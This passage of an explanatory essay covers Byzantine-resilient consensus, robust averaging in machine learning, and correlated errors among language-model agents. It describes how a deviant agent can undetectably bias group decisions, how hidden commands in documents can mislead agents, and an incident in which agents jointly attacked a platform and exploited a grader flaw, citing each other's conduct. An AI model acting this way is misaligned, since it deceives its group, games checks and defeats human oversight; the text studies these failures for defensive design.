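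A deviant that keeps repeating 8 breaks the update rule, so the signed record described earlier would expose it. It can avoid exposure by lying only once, about its starting value. If it claims to start at 8 and then follows W-MSR exactly, the group settles at 6.4, and the deviant sends the same messages as an honest agent that started at 8.

The honest agents still agree on a value between 0 and 8, as the theorems guarantee. Validity only keeps the result within the range of honest values, so it protects a group less when its honest members are further apart. In the example, the deviant moves the result by 29 per cent of the distance between the lowest and highest honest values. If three honest thermometers differ by 0.2 degrees, the same behaviour shifts the agreed temperature by about 0.06 degrees, which hardly matters. But if three agents in a staffing task honestly estimate that 10,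 14 and 18 workers are needed, a fourth whose values have drifted towards low wage costs can say 10 every time and bring the group's estimate down from 14 to 11.67.

Anand and Pappas would not have noticed this problem in their experiments, because they checked only whether the honest agents ended with the same number, and here the honest agents do.

### How much a better filter could help

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure how far deviants can push the result of an averaging rule from the honest average. They divide the squared distance between the two by the variance of the honest values and take the largest ratio possible. With *f* deviants among *n* agents, any rule for which this worst case is finite has a worst case of at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), which is 1/2 for one deviant among four agents.

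To see where this floor comes from, suppose four agents report 12, 12, 12 and 20. If the deviant reported 20, the honest agents all reported 12, and the rule has to return 12. But if the deviant reported 12, the honest average is 14.67. The rule's inputs are the same in both cases, so it returns 12 again and is off by 2.67. The squared error is 7.1, half the variance of the honest reports (12, 12 and 20), which is 14.2.

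In the example with 0, 4 and 8, the ratio is 0.51 when the deviant always sends 8. Another rule might do better on those numbers, but it would do about as badly on others. Larger groups do better if deviants are rare. With ten deviants among 100 agents, the floor is 0.125, but with 33 it rises to 0.97, which allows an error of almost one standard deviation of the honest values.

### Why no algorithm can always find the honest optimum

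So far each agent has had one preferred number. In distributed optimisation, each agent instead has a cost function, which measures how bad each outcome would be for it, and the group looks for the outcome with the lowest average cost. If each agent's cost is the squared distance from its preferred number, the best outcome for the group is the average of the preferred numbers. A deviant's costs should not count, so the natural goal is the lowest average cost among the honest agents.

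Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, proved that no algorithm can always reach this goal if even one agent may be deviant. Their proof, like the one for three agents, compares situations that honest agents cannot tell apart. With four agents, let the costs of an outcome *x* be (*x* + 1)², *x*², *x*² and (*x* − 1)², ignoring irrelevant constants. All four agents follow the algorithm exactly, but one has made up its cost function.

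If the last agent is the deviant, the honest agents prefer −1, 0 and 0, so their optimum lies between −1 and 0. If the first agent is the deviant, the honest agents prefer 0, 0 and 1, so their optimum lies between 0 and 1. The middle two agents receive the same messages in both cases, so they must choose the same outcome, and only 0 lies in both ranges. But the honest agents' optimum is −1/3 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, so the algorithm is wrong in both cases.

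*Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) proves a harsher result about algorithms that find the optimum whenever every agent is honest. If agents may have any convex cost function of limited steepness, a single deviant can lead such an algorithm to any outcome the deviant chooses. It does this by reporting a cost function whose slope at that outcome exactly cancels the sum of the other agents' slopes. Nobody can detect the lie, because an honest agent could have had the same cost function.

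The reported preference can even look moderate. Suppose the honest agents have squared-distance costs around 0, 4 and 8, and the deviant also claims to prefer 8 but reports a cost a hundred times as steep. The outcome with the lowest average cost is then 7.88. If a group lets its members report how strong their preferences are, deviants can lie about that strength as well as about which outcome they prefer.

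Sundaram and Gharesifard conclude that a designer has to trade optimality against resilience. Su and Vaidya show that a group of *n* agents, at most *f* of them deviant, can still find an outcome that is optimal for *some* weighted average of the honest agents' costs if *n* > 3*f*. All but *f* of the honest agents have a substantial weight in that average, and no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight to more of them.

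One of their algorithms has every agent distribute its whole cost function through a protocol that prevents equivocation. The agents compare the slopes of all the cost functions at each possible outcome, drop up to *f* of the steepest in each direction, and choose an outcome where the remaining slopes sum to zero. With squared-distance costs around 0, 4, 8 and a false 8, this amounts to averaging the middle two preferred numbers, 4 and 8, to get 6. At least two of the three honest agents are guaranteed a weight of at least a quarter. The third may have no weight, even if it has a fact that the others lack.

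Sundaram and Gharesifard's own method stays closer to W-MSR. In each round, an agent trims and averages as usual, then takes a small step that lowers its own cost. If the network is robust enough, the honest agents come to agree on a value within the range of their own preferred outcomes. Pirani and colleagues add that under some attacks the shared value can keep moving within that range and never settle.

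This protection can worsen the group's result even when every agent is honest. In an example from Sundaram and Gharesifard, some agents prefer a value *a* while the others prefer 0, and no agent that prefers 0 has more than *f* neighbours that prefer *a*. The whole group settles at 0. On the ring of 1,000 agents described earlier, with *f* = 1, if every fifth agent preferred 10 and the rest preferred 0, the optimum would be 2, but the group would settle at 0. The 200 honest agents that preferred 10 would have no influence. If they preferred 100 instead, the optimum would be 20 and the result would still be 0.

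According to Pirani and colleagues, a group can reach the exact honest optimum only if the honest agents' costs are redundant, meaning roughly that leaving out any 2*f* agents does not change the optimum. Sensors that measure the same quantity come close to this condition, but agents with private facts or different priorities usually do not.

### Robust averaging in machine learning

The same problem arises in distributed training, where each computer, or worker, holds some of the data. In every round, each worker computes an update, a long list of small changes to the model's parameters, and a server averages the updates and applies the result. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) studied a version without a trusted server in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*. They proved that this kind of learning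 is equivalent to a form of agreement in which members must end near the average of the honest members' values, so an impossibility result for one also applies to the other.

The first defences discarded outlying updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that plain averaging, like any other linear combination of the updates, cannot tolerate even one Byzantine worker. They proposed Krum, which selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed two other rules, which take the median or the trimmed mean of each parameter separately, and proved that the error of the trimmed mean shrinks at essentially the best possible rate.

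These defences were designed to counter conspicuous deviants. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) then found in *A Little Is Enough* that small, coordinated changes could defeat Krum, the trimmed mean and a combination of the two.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020; conference version 2021) explains why small deviations can cause lasting error and proposes a defence. Honest updates vary from round to round because each worker computes them from a random sample of its data. A rule that uses only the current round's updates cannot distinguish a small push from this noise, and the pushes add up. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, however long training lasts, any such rule can be left with an error at least of the order of *δσ*²/*μ*, where *δ* is the share of deviants, *σ*² is the variance of the honest updates, and *μ* measures how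 strongly the training objective pulls the model back towards its optimum.

One defence has each worker send a running average of its updates, known as momentum, instead of its latest update. Random errors largely cancel in this average, but a steady push in one direction does not. If the errors are independent, an average over 100 rounds varies only a tenth as much as a single update, so a deviant can push only about a tenth as far without standing out.

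This works only if the same workers remain deviant throughout. It fails against mobile faults, where different workers deviate in each round, even if their number stays within the limit. A worker's history is then a poor guide to its next message, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that no algorithm can converge to the optimum in that case.

Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that filters can spoil training even when no agent is deviant. In one test on images of handwritten digits, half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and the other eight digits were progressively rarer. Models trained with Krum or median-based rules learned only the two most common digits. Updates from the rarer digits were honest but unusual, so the rules never selected them.

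Momentum reduces noise, but it doesn't remove lasting differences between workers. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly patients, their updates will differ no matter how long they are averaged. The usual response, according to *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), is to average the updates within small groups before filtering them.

By 2026 the limits of this approach were fairly clear. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that momentum removes the lasting error caused by noise but not the lasting error caused by differences between honest workers, and that training methods of this kind cannot avoid this second error. In the simplest case the second error is proportional to *κG*², where *κ* is the filter's worst-case ratio, as defined by Bareilles and colleagues, and *G*² is an upper bound on the average squared difference between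 the honest workers' expected updates and their mean. Since *κ* cannot fall below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), no filter can eliminate this error while there are deviants and the honest workers' data differ.

The filters themselves can still be improved. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that MultiKrum, a variant of Krum that averages several updates and that many practitioners prefer, is robust. If it keeps *n* − *f* of the updates and deviants make up less than a third of the workers, its worst-case ratio is at least four times the floor.

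### When decisions repeat

The consensus theorems cover one decision from fixed starting values. A collective that works for months makes many decisions, and earlier results influence later proposals. Suppose the honest agents adopt each result, and new facts then spread their values apart by the same amount as before. The first decision was 6.33, so they start the second from 2.33, 6.33 and 10.33, and the deviant now sends 10.33. Each number is 2.33 higher than in the first decision, so the group settles at 8.67.

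After two decisions the group has left its original range of 0 to 8. After ten it has moved by about 23, from 4 to 27.3, although every result lay within the honest range at the time. Honest mistakes would usually do less harm because they point in different directions. Ten random shifts of 2.33, each equally likely to go up or down, would typically move the group by about 7. An agent whose values have drifted pushes the same way every time, even without a plan.

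This illustration uses numbers chosen for convenience, and the experiments with language-model agents described so far do not test it. It assumes that nothing pulls the honest agents back toward their starting positions and that their disagreement never shrinks. The closest published support is Karimireddy and colleagues' proof, which also concerns small pushes that accumulate. In their setting, the training data keep pulling the model back, so the error stays bounded, but the bound grows without limit as *μ* approaches zero. A collective that starts each decision only from its last one has no such pull.

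### Limiting the drift

A designer can limit this drift by having the honest agents pull their proposals toward a fixed reference point. Suppose that before each decision they centre their proposals halfway between the last result and the original value of 4. The deviant can then never move the group by more than 4.67 in total, however many decisions it takes part in. If the reference has a weight of only one tenth, the limit rises to about 23.

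The reference has to come from outside the deliberations, or it will drift with them. Ruan and colleagues mention training methods that score each worker against clean data held by the server, and note that such data are often unavailable. For AI agents, the reference might be a set of past cases that people have judged, or a written statement of the group's purpose, although agents could gradually interpret the statement differently. A fixed reference also slows legitimate change. If a firm's orders double, agents tied to last year's staffing level will take longer to hire enough people.

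Another remedy is to track each agent's bias across decisions. Suppose the honest agents take the low, middle and high positions at random in each decision. After ten decisions, an honest agent's proposals will typically average within about 1 of the centre, while the deviant's average is 4 above it. The group could give less weight to an agent with a persistent bias, or filter these averages instead of single proposals. But an honest agent that always asks for more workers, because it alone sees the late orders, would have the same record as the deviant. In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, momentum cannot remove lasting differences of this kind.

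Zheng and colleagues go further and try to undo the bias in average consensus. Each agent sends its new value along with the neighbours' values it used in the calculation. The neighbours repeat the calculation, and if the result does not match, they adjust their own values to offset the error. They can also cut off an agent that keeps causing errors. The remaining agents then reach the exact average of their starting values, provided no two deviants are neighbours and each deviant sends the same message to everyone.

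Like a signed record, this method would catch a deviant that keeps repeating 8, but not one that lies only about its starting value. Because the method does not trim, a deviant in the four-agent example that claims to start at 100 would bring the group to 28, while W-MSR would have kept the result below 8. A designer must therefore choose, as Sundaram and Gharesifard describe, between a method that finds the exact average when everyone is honest and one that limits how far a liar can move the result.

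Designers can also try to narrow the spread among honest agents. The deviant gains 29 per cent of that spread per decision, so halving the spread reduces the drift over ten decisions from about 23 to about 12. If the spread instead halves after every decision, the total drift never exceeds 4.67.

Averaging within small groups before filtering, as in machine learning, helps less than it seems to. Suppose 100 agents, five of them deviant, form random groups of four, and each group submits its average. If honest proposals vary independently, the averages vary half as much as single proposals. But the five deviants may affect five of the 25 averages, which raises their share from 5 to 20 per cent. Grouping followed by filtering is itself an averaging rule, so it cannot beat the floor of *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) for the original group. It can only help filters that are well above that floor.

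A better way to narrow the spread is to let agents share their facts before they make proposals, as Gao's groups did when they exchanged explanations. Honest agents that know about the same orders have less reason to disagree, and a deviant that still asks for far fewer workers is easier to notice. A deviant can also use the discussion to mislead the other agents, so they need to be able to check the facts that are shared.

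## Deviance with a common cause

Agents that run on the same model, follow the same prompt or read the same memory can all go wrong in a single round, even if they never exchange a message. Deviance that spreads by contact takes longer, so other agents may have time to react.

The theorems of Byzantine fault tolerance don't assume that failures are independent, though people often say they do. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), for example, attributes this assumption to Byzantine fault tolerance and calls it unsafe for language models. The theorems allow up to *f* deviants to share a cause, coordinate every message and follow a common plan. In the proof that six agents cannot tolerate two deviants, a single machine simulates both of them. A protocol with *f* = 3 withstands three copies of one faulty model just as well as three unrelated faults.

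Correlation changes how likely a group is to have more than *f* deviants. Suppose each of ten agents deviates in 10 per cent of decisions, and the protocol tolerates up to three deviants. More than three agents deviate in 1.3 per cent of decisions if they deviate independently, but in 10 per cent if all ten always deviate together.

The last column of the table covers an intermediate case. A shared fault causes every agent to deviate in 2 per cent of decisions, and the agents otherwise deviate independently, at a rate that brings each agent's total to 10 per cent.

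| Agents | *f* | Limit exceeded if independent | Limit exceeded if always together | Limit exceeded with a 2 per cent shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 31 | 10 | 0.013% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 33 | under one in ten billion | 10% | 2.0% |

Adding agents makes independent deviance almost harmless but does not protect against a shared fault. Ten agents include one deviant on average in all three cases. When agents deviate independently, 65 per cent of decisions involve at least one deviant, but the protocol nearly always tolerates them. When they deviate together, 90 per cent of decisions involve no deviants, but in the other 10 per cent all ten agents deviate, so the protocol has no honest agents to protect.

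A trimming filter can even help a shared error spread to the whole group. Suppose eight of ten agents misread the staffing brief in the same way and estimate 12 workers, while two read it correctly and estimate 18. With *f* = 3, the filter removes the influence of the two correct agents, as it did with the agent that knew about the large new order, and the whole group eventually settles at 12.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

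Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes a majority vote. The vote is most useful if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. As Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 27 programmers at two universities, who did not communicate, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

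Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how this could happen: some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their argument to an AI system that writes code and another that checks it. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the writer makes a mistake on task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses it. Even if chance affects the two separately on each task, the share of tasks on which a mistake gets through is

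E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

where E stands for the average over all tasks and Cov for the covariance, which is positive when the same tasks are hard for both.

Suppose both systems fail on 55 per cent of the hardest tenth of tasks and on 5 per cent of the rest. Each system then fails on 10 per cent of tasks overall, and a designer who assumed independence would expect 1 per cent of tasks to end in an undetected mistake. The true figure is 3.25 per cent, and almost all of those mistakes occur on the hard tasks.

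Two language models also have more in common than two human programmers do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with an expected 13 per cent.

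Some of this overlap would occur without any shared training, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Replacing weak agents with stronger ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

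Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

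It equals 0 when two models agree only as often as their accuracies imply. It also depends on which wrong answers they tend to give and how confident they are.

Goel and colleagues then had models mark one another's free-text answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41). This weakens any defence in which agents score the messages they receive, because an agent is likely to accept a mistake that it would have made itself.

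### How many votes a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If *n* agents make errors with an average pairwise correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent votes is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

If each agent's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent errors has variance *v*/*n*. If each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, so the group has only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) effective votes. This number falls from *n* when *ρ* = 0 to one when *ρ* = 1, and for any *ρ* > 0 it cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, however many agents join.

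Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. In the main test, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.5.

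Kohli also simulated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. The table compares the simulated accuracy with the actual results on the main test and three others.

| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
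| Relation between sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| More plausible of two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Better of two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas Kohli's model of independent judges predicted fewer than one such pair. When the judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, and more elaborate ways of combining their votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

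Many of these sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be minority readings. But even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

The judges would have exceeded the Byzantine limit even if their errors had been uncorrelated. Nine agents can tolerate at most two equivocating deviants, and these judges made 2.9 errors per pair on average. A majority vote can still work at that error rate if different agents err each time, and Kohli's predicted accuracies show how well, but correlation removes most of that benefit.

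Shared errors also limit what an infinitely large committee can do. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each agent's judgement as a mixture of a component that all agents share and one of its own. If each agent is right with probability *p*, which is above one half, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

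as the committee grows. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and *ρ* here is the correlation between the agents' underlying judgements, which is usually higher than the correlation between their errors. If each agent is right 80 per cent of the time and *ρ* is 0.6, the majority will be wrong about 14 per cent of the time however many agents vote. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that even the best possible way of combining the votes cannot beat this limit in such a model.

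A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, code and answers to trick questions. Open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00. A majority vote over three such runs was hardly better than a single run, so ten agents with the same model and prompt may provide little more information than one.

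Correlated errors are common on specialised questions too. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote missed a right answer that some model had given on about 14 per cent of the questions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, use the term "confabulation consensus" for this kind of failure, in which a shared error outvotes a correct minority.

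The vote also lost for reasons other than correlation. The weakest model answered only 57.7 per cent of the questions correctly, but its vote counted as much as the best model's. Some of the hardest questions also referred to documents that the models had not seen. A group can choose its best model only if somebody has tested all its models on questions with known answers, so a vote may still be the safer choice for a new kind of question.

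### From shared mistakes to shared misalignment

All these studies measure mistakes on questions with an accepted answer. They do not show how often agents' values drift in the same direction, or how often agents break the same rule for the same reason. The evidence on both comes mainly from incidents.

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, sees the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that misalignment can be highly correlated across agents. On this view, an agent can be dangerous without a lasting hidden goal. Its situation may lead it to start misbehaving, and other copies in the same situation are then likely to do the same. Some of the agents justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were doing it.

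Agents can start misbehaving together without contacting one another. Agents at one company may all work in the same code repository, for instance, and something in it could trigger the same misbehaviour in every agent that reads it. Anderson argues that developers should therefore worry more about a large group of agents suddenly becoming deviant. A test that finds no hidden long-term goal in a model would not rule this out.

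Training can also be a shared cause. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under the direction of other agents. Such training affects every copy of a model, in every group the copy joins.

However, we cannot tell from the incident how strong a common cause was, because the agents also exchanged messages. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. Anderson also points out that an agent would probably have found the others' message board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. He calls parts of his account speculative.

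The Google DeepMind swarm described earlier suggests that copies of a model do not always behave the same way. All its agents ran the same model, yet most of those that knew about the flaw in the grader objected to exploiting it. Differences in timing and in what the agents had read were apparently enough to make them act differently. But the agents that cheated had the same incentives, so a single cause could explain why they all did it.

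An attacker can also create a common cause on purpose. If a hidden command in a document misleads one agent, it will probably mislead others with the same model and instructions. Ghanem lists several sources of shared weakness, including prompts, tools and poisoned training data. A designer who estimates the chance of a shared failure from past accidents may therefore badly underestimate it.

### What diversity achieves

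The obvious remedy is to build the group from different models. How much this helps depends on the number of model families as well as the number of agents. Suppose 100 agents use a protocol with *f* = 33, and each family independently deviates as a block in 10 per cent of decisions. With one family, the group exceeds its limit in 10 per cent of decisions. With two families of 50, it does so in 19 per cent, because either family alone is large enough to exceed the limit, although half the agents often remain honest. With four families of 25 the figure is 5.2 per cent, and with ten families of ten it is 1.3 per cent, the same as for ten independent agents.

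No single family should therefore have more than *f* members, and a group needs many families before the risk becomes small. Even these figures are optimistic, because real families do not fail independently.

He and Yu built Semantic Quorum Assurance, a system that enforces diversity when AI agents manage a company's cloud computers.

1. An agent proposes a change, such as deleting old backups, and attaches the evidence behind it.
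2. A program scores the risk and selects two, four or seven other agents as validators. They must come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. No two of them may have too high a correlation between their past errors, and the limit is stricter for riskier changes.
3. The validators vote. The program weights each approval by the validator's record and calibrated confidence, and some roles can veto a change.
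4. A separate program carries out the change only if the votes meet the requirements.

He and Yu tested the system on made-up but realistic scenarios. A single agent that checked its own proposals approved 18.5 per cent of the unsafe changes. Panels of validators that all ran the same model did no better, approving 21.0 per cent. The full system approved 0.3 per cent. Removing the diversity requirements raised that figure to 6.9 per cent, and removing the vetoes raised it to 3.7 per cent.

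This is the largest gain from diversity in any of these studies, but some of it may come from better validators, because the same-model panels used a compact, fast model while the full system could also use two leading models. He and Yu wrote the templates for the scenarios, and the 0.3 per cent corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials. When they simulated validators whose failures were perfectly correlated, the system approved 8.4 per cent of unsafe changes.

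Ron and colleagues got a more modest result when they repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed an initial test and were then run on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

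Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the share with no failures rose from 56 to 68 per cent. The median was zero in both cases.

One very bad program accounts for much of the improvement in the mean. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures, while the other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting in a group of three removes a fault that only one program has, because the other two outvote it. It cannot remove a fault that two of them share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

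Varying the company or programming language is only a rough way to obtain diversity, since the models may still behave alike. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most closely correlated pairs of judges came from two different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why mixing families may also achieve little when it does reduce correlation. If two agents accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

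*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two agents each accept 20 per cent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both will accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. If an equally accurate agent from another family replaces one of them and lowers the correlation to 0.26, this falls to 8.2 per cent. But if the new agent is slightly worse and accepts 25 per cent of false claims, it falls only to 9.5 per cent, and most of the benefit is lost.

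Gorbett and colleagues measured this in 15 open models, with small classifiers that read each model's internal activations to tell whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

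A designer may do better by measuring how differently models behave. For *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program shortened two models' replies together. Replies with a similar structure compress better together than apart. They corrected for length and choice of characters, then used the result to select the most diverse groups of five models.

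On separate sets of exam-style questions, majority votes by these groups produced about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups, and slightly more right ones. The method needs no answer key, so a collective could use it before starting work on a new problem. However, Tieman and Markou have not yet tested it on agents that use tools or work together.

A designer with an answer key can choose models by how much each adds to the rest. Turkmen and colleagues start with the most informative model, then repeatedly add the one whose answers add the most information about the truth, given the answers already collected. In one of their examples, a group of mostly GPT models with an average accuracy of 81 per cent got a medical question wrong, while a more varied group with an average of 72 per cent got it right. They report that their method consistently did better than choosing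 the most accurate models.

A group can adjust its voting rule even when its members are fixed. Li and Hai chose the number of approvals each committee needed by weighing the harm of accepting something bad against the harm of rejecting something good. This reduced the average loss by about 13 per cent compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for the measured correlations brought the total reduction to 15.7 per cent.

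### What models trained on the same data still share

Two companies can use different architectures, staff and safety training, but their models will probably have learned from many of the same public texts. Ghanem notes that changing vendors typically doesn't remove this overlap. If those texts repeat a false claim or an insecure way of writing code, every model may learn it, and adding another model trained on them then adds another vote for the same mistake.

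Such an error is hard to notice because all the agents agree. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check needs no answer key. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. But the check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is how a widely repeated misconception would probably appear.

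Checks that do not rely on a model can catch errors that a different model would miss. Ghanem recommends tools that do not learn from data, such as formal proofs and programs that analyse code by fixed rules. These do not inherit the models' misconceptions, but they cover only the types of fault they were built to detect. For questions of fact, a group can consult a source outside the models, such as a sensor reading or the order book in the staffing task.

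No such tool can decide what the group's goals should be, so Ghanem leaves authority over the specification to people, while acknowledging that people have shared biases too. For example, if a staffing brief sets no limit on working hours, every agent can follow it correctly, and every program can confirm that they did, even though the plan exhausts the workforce.
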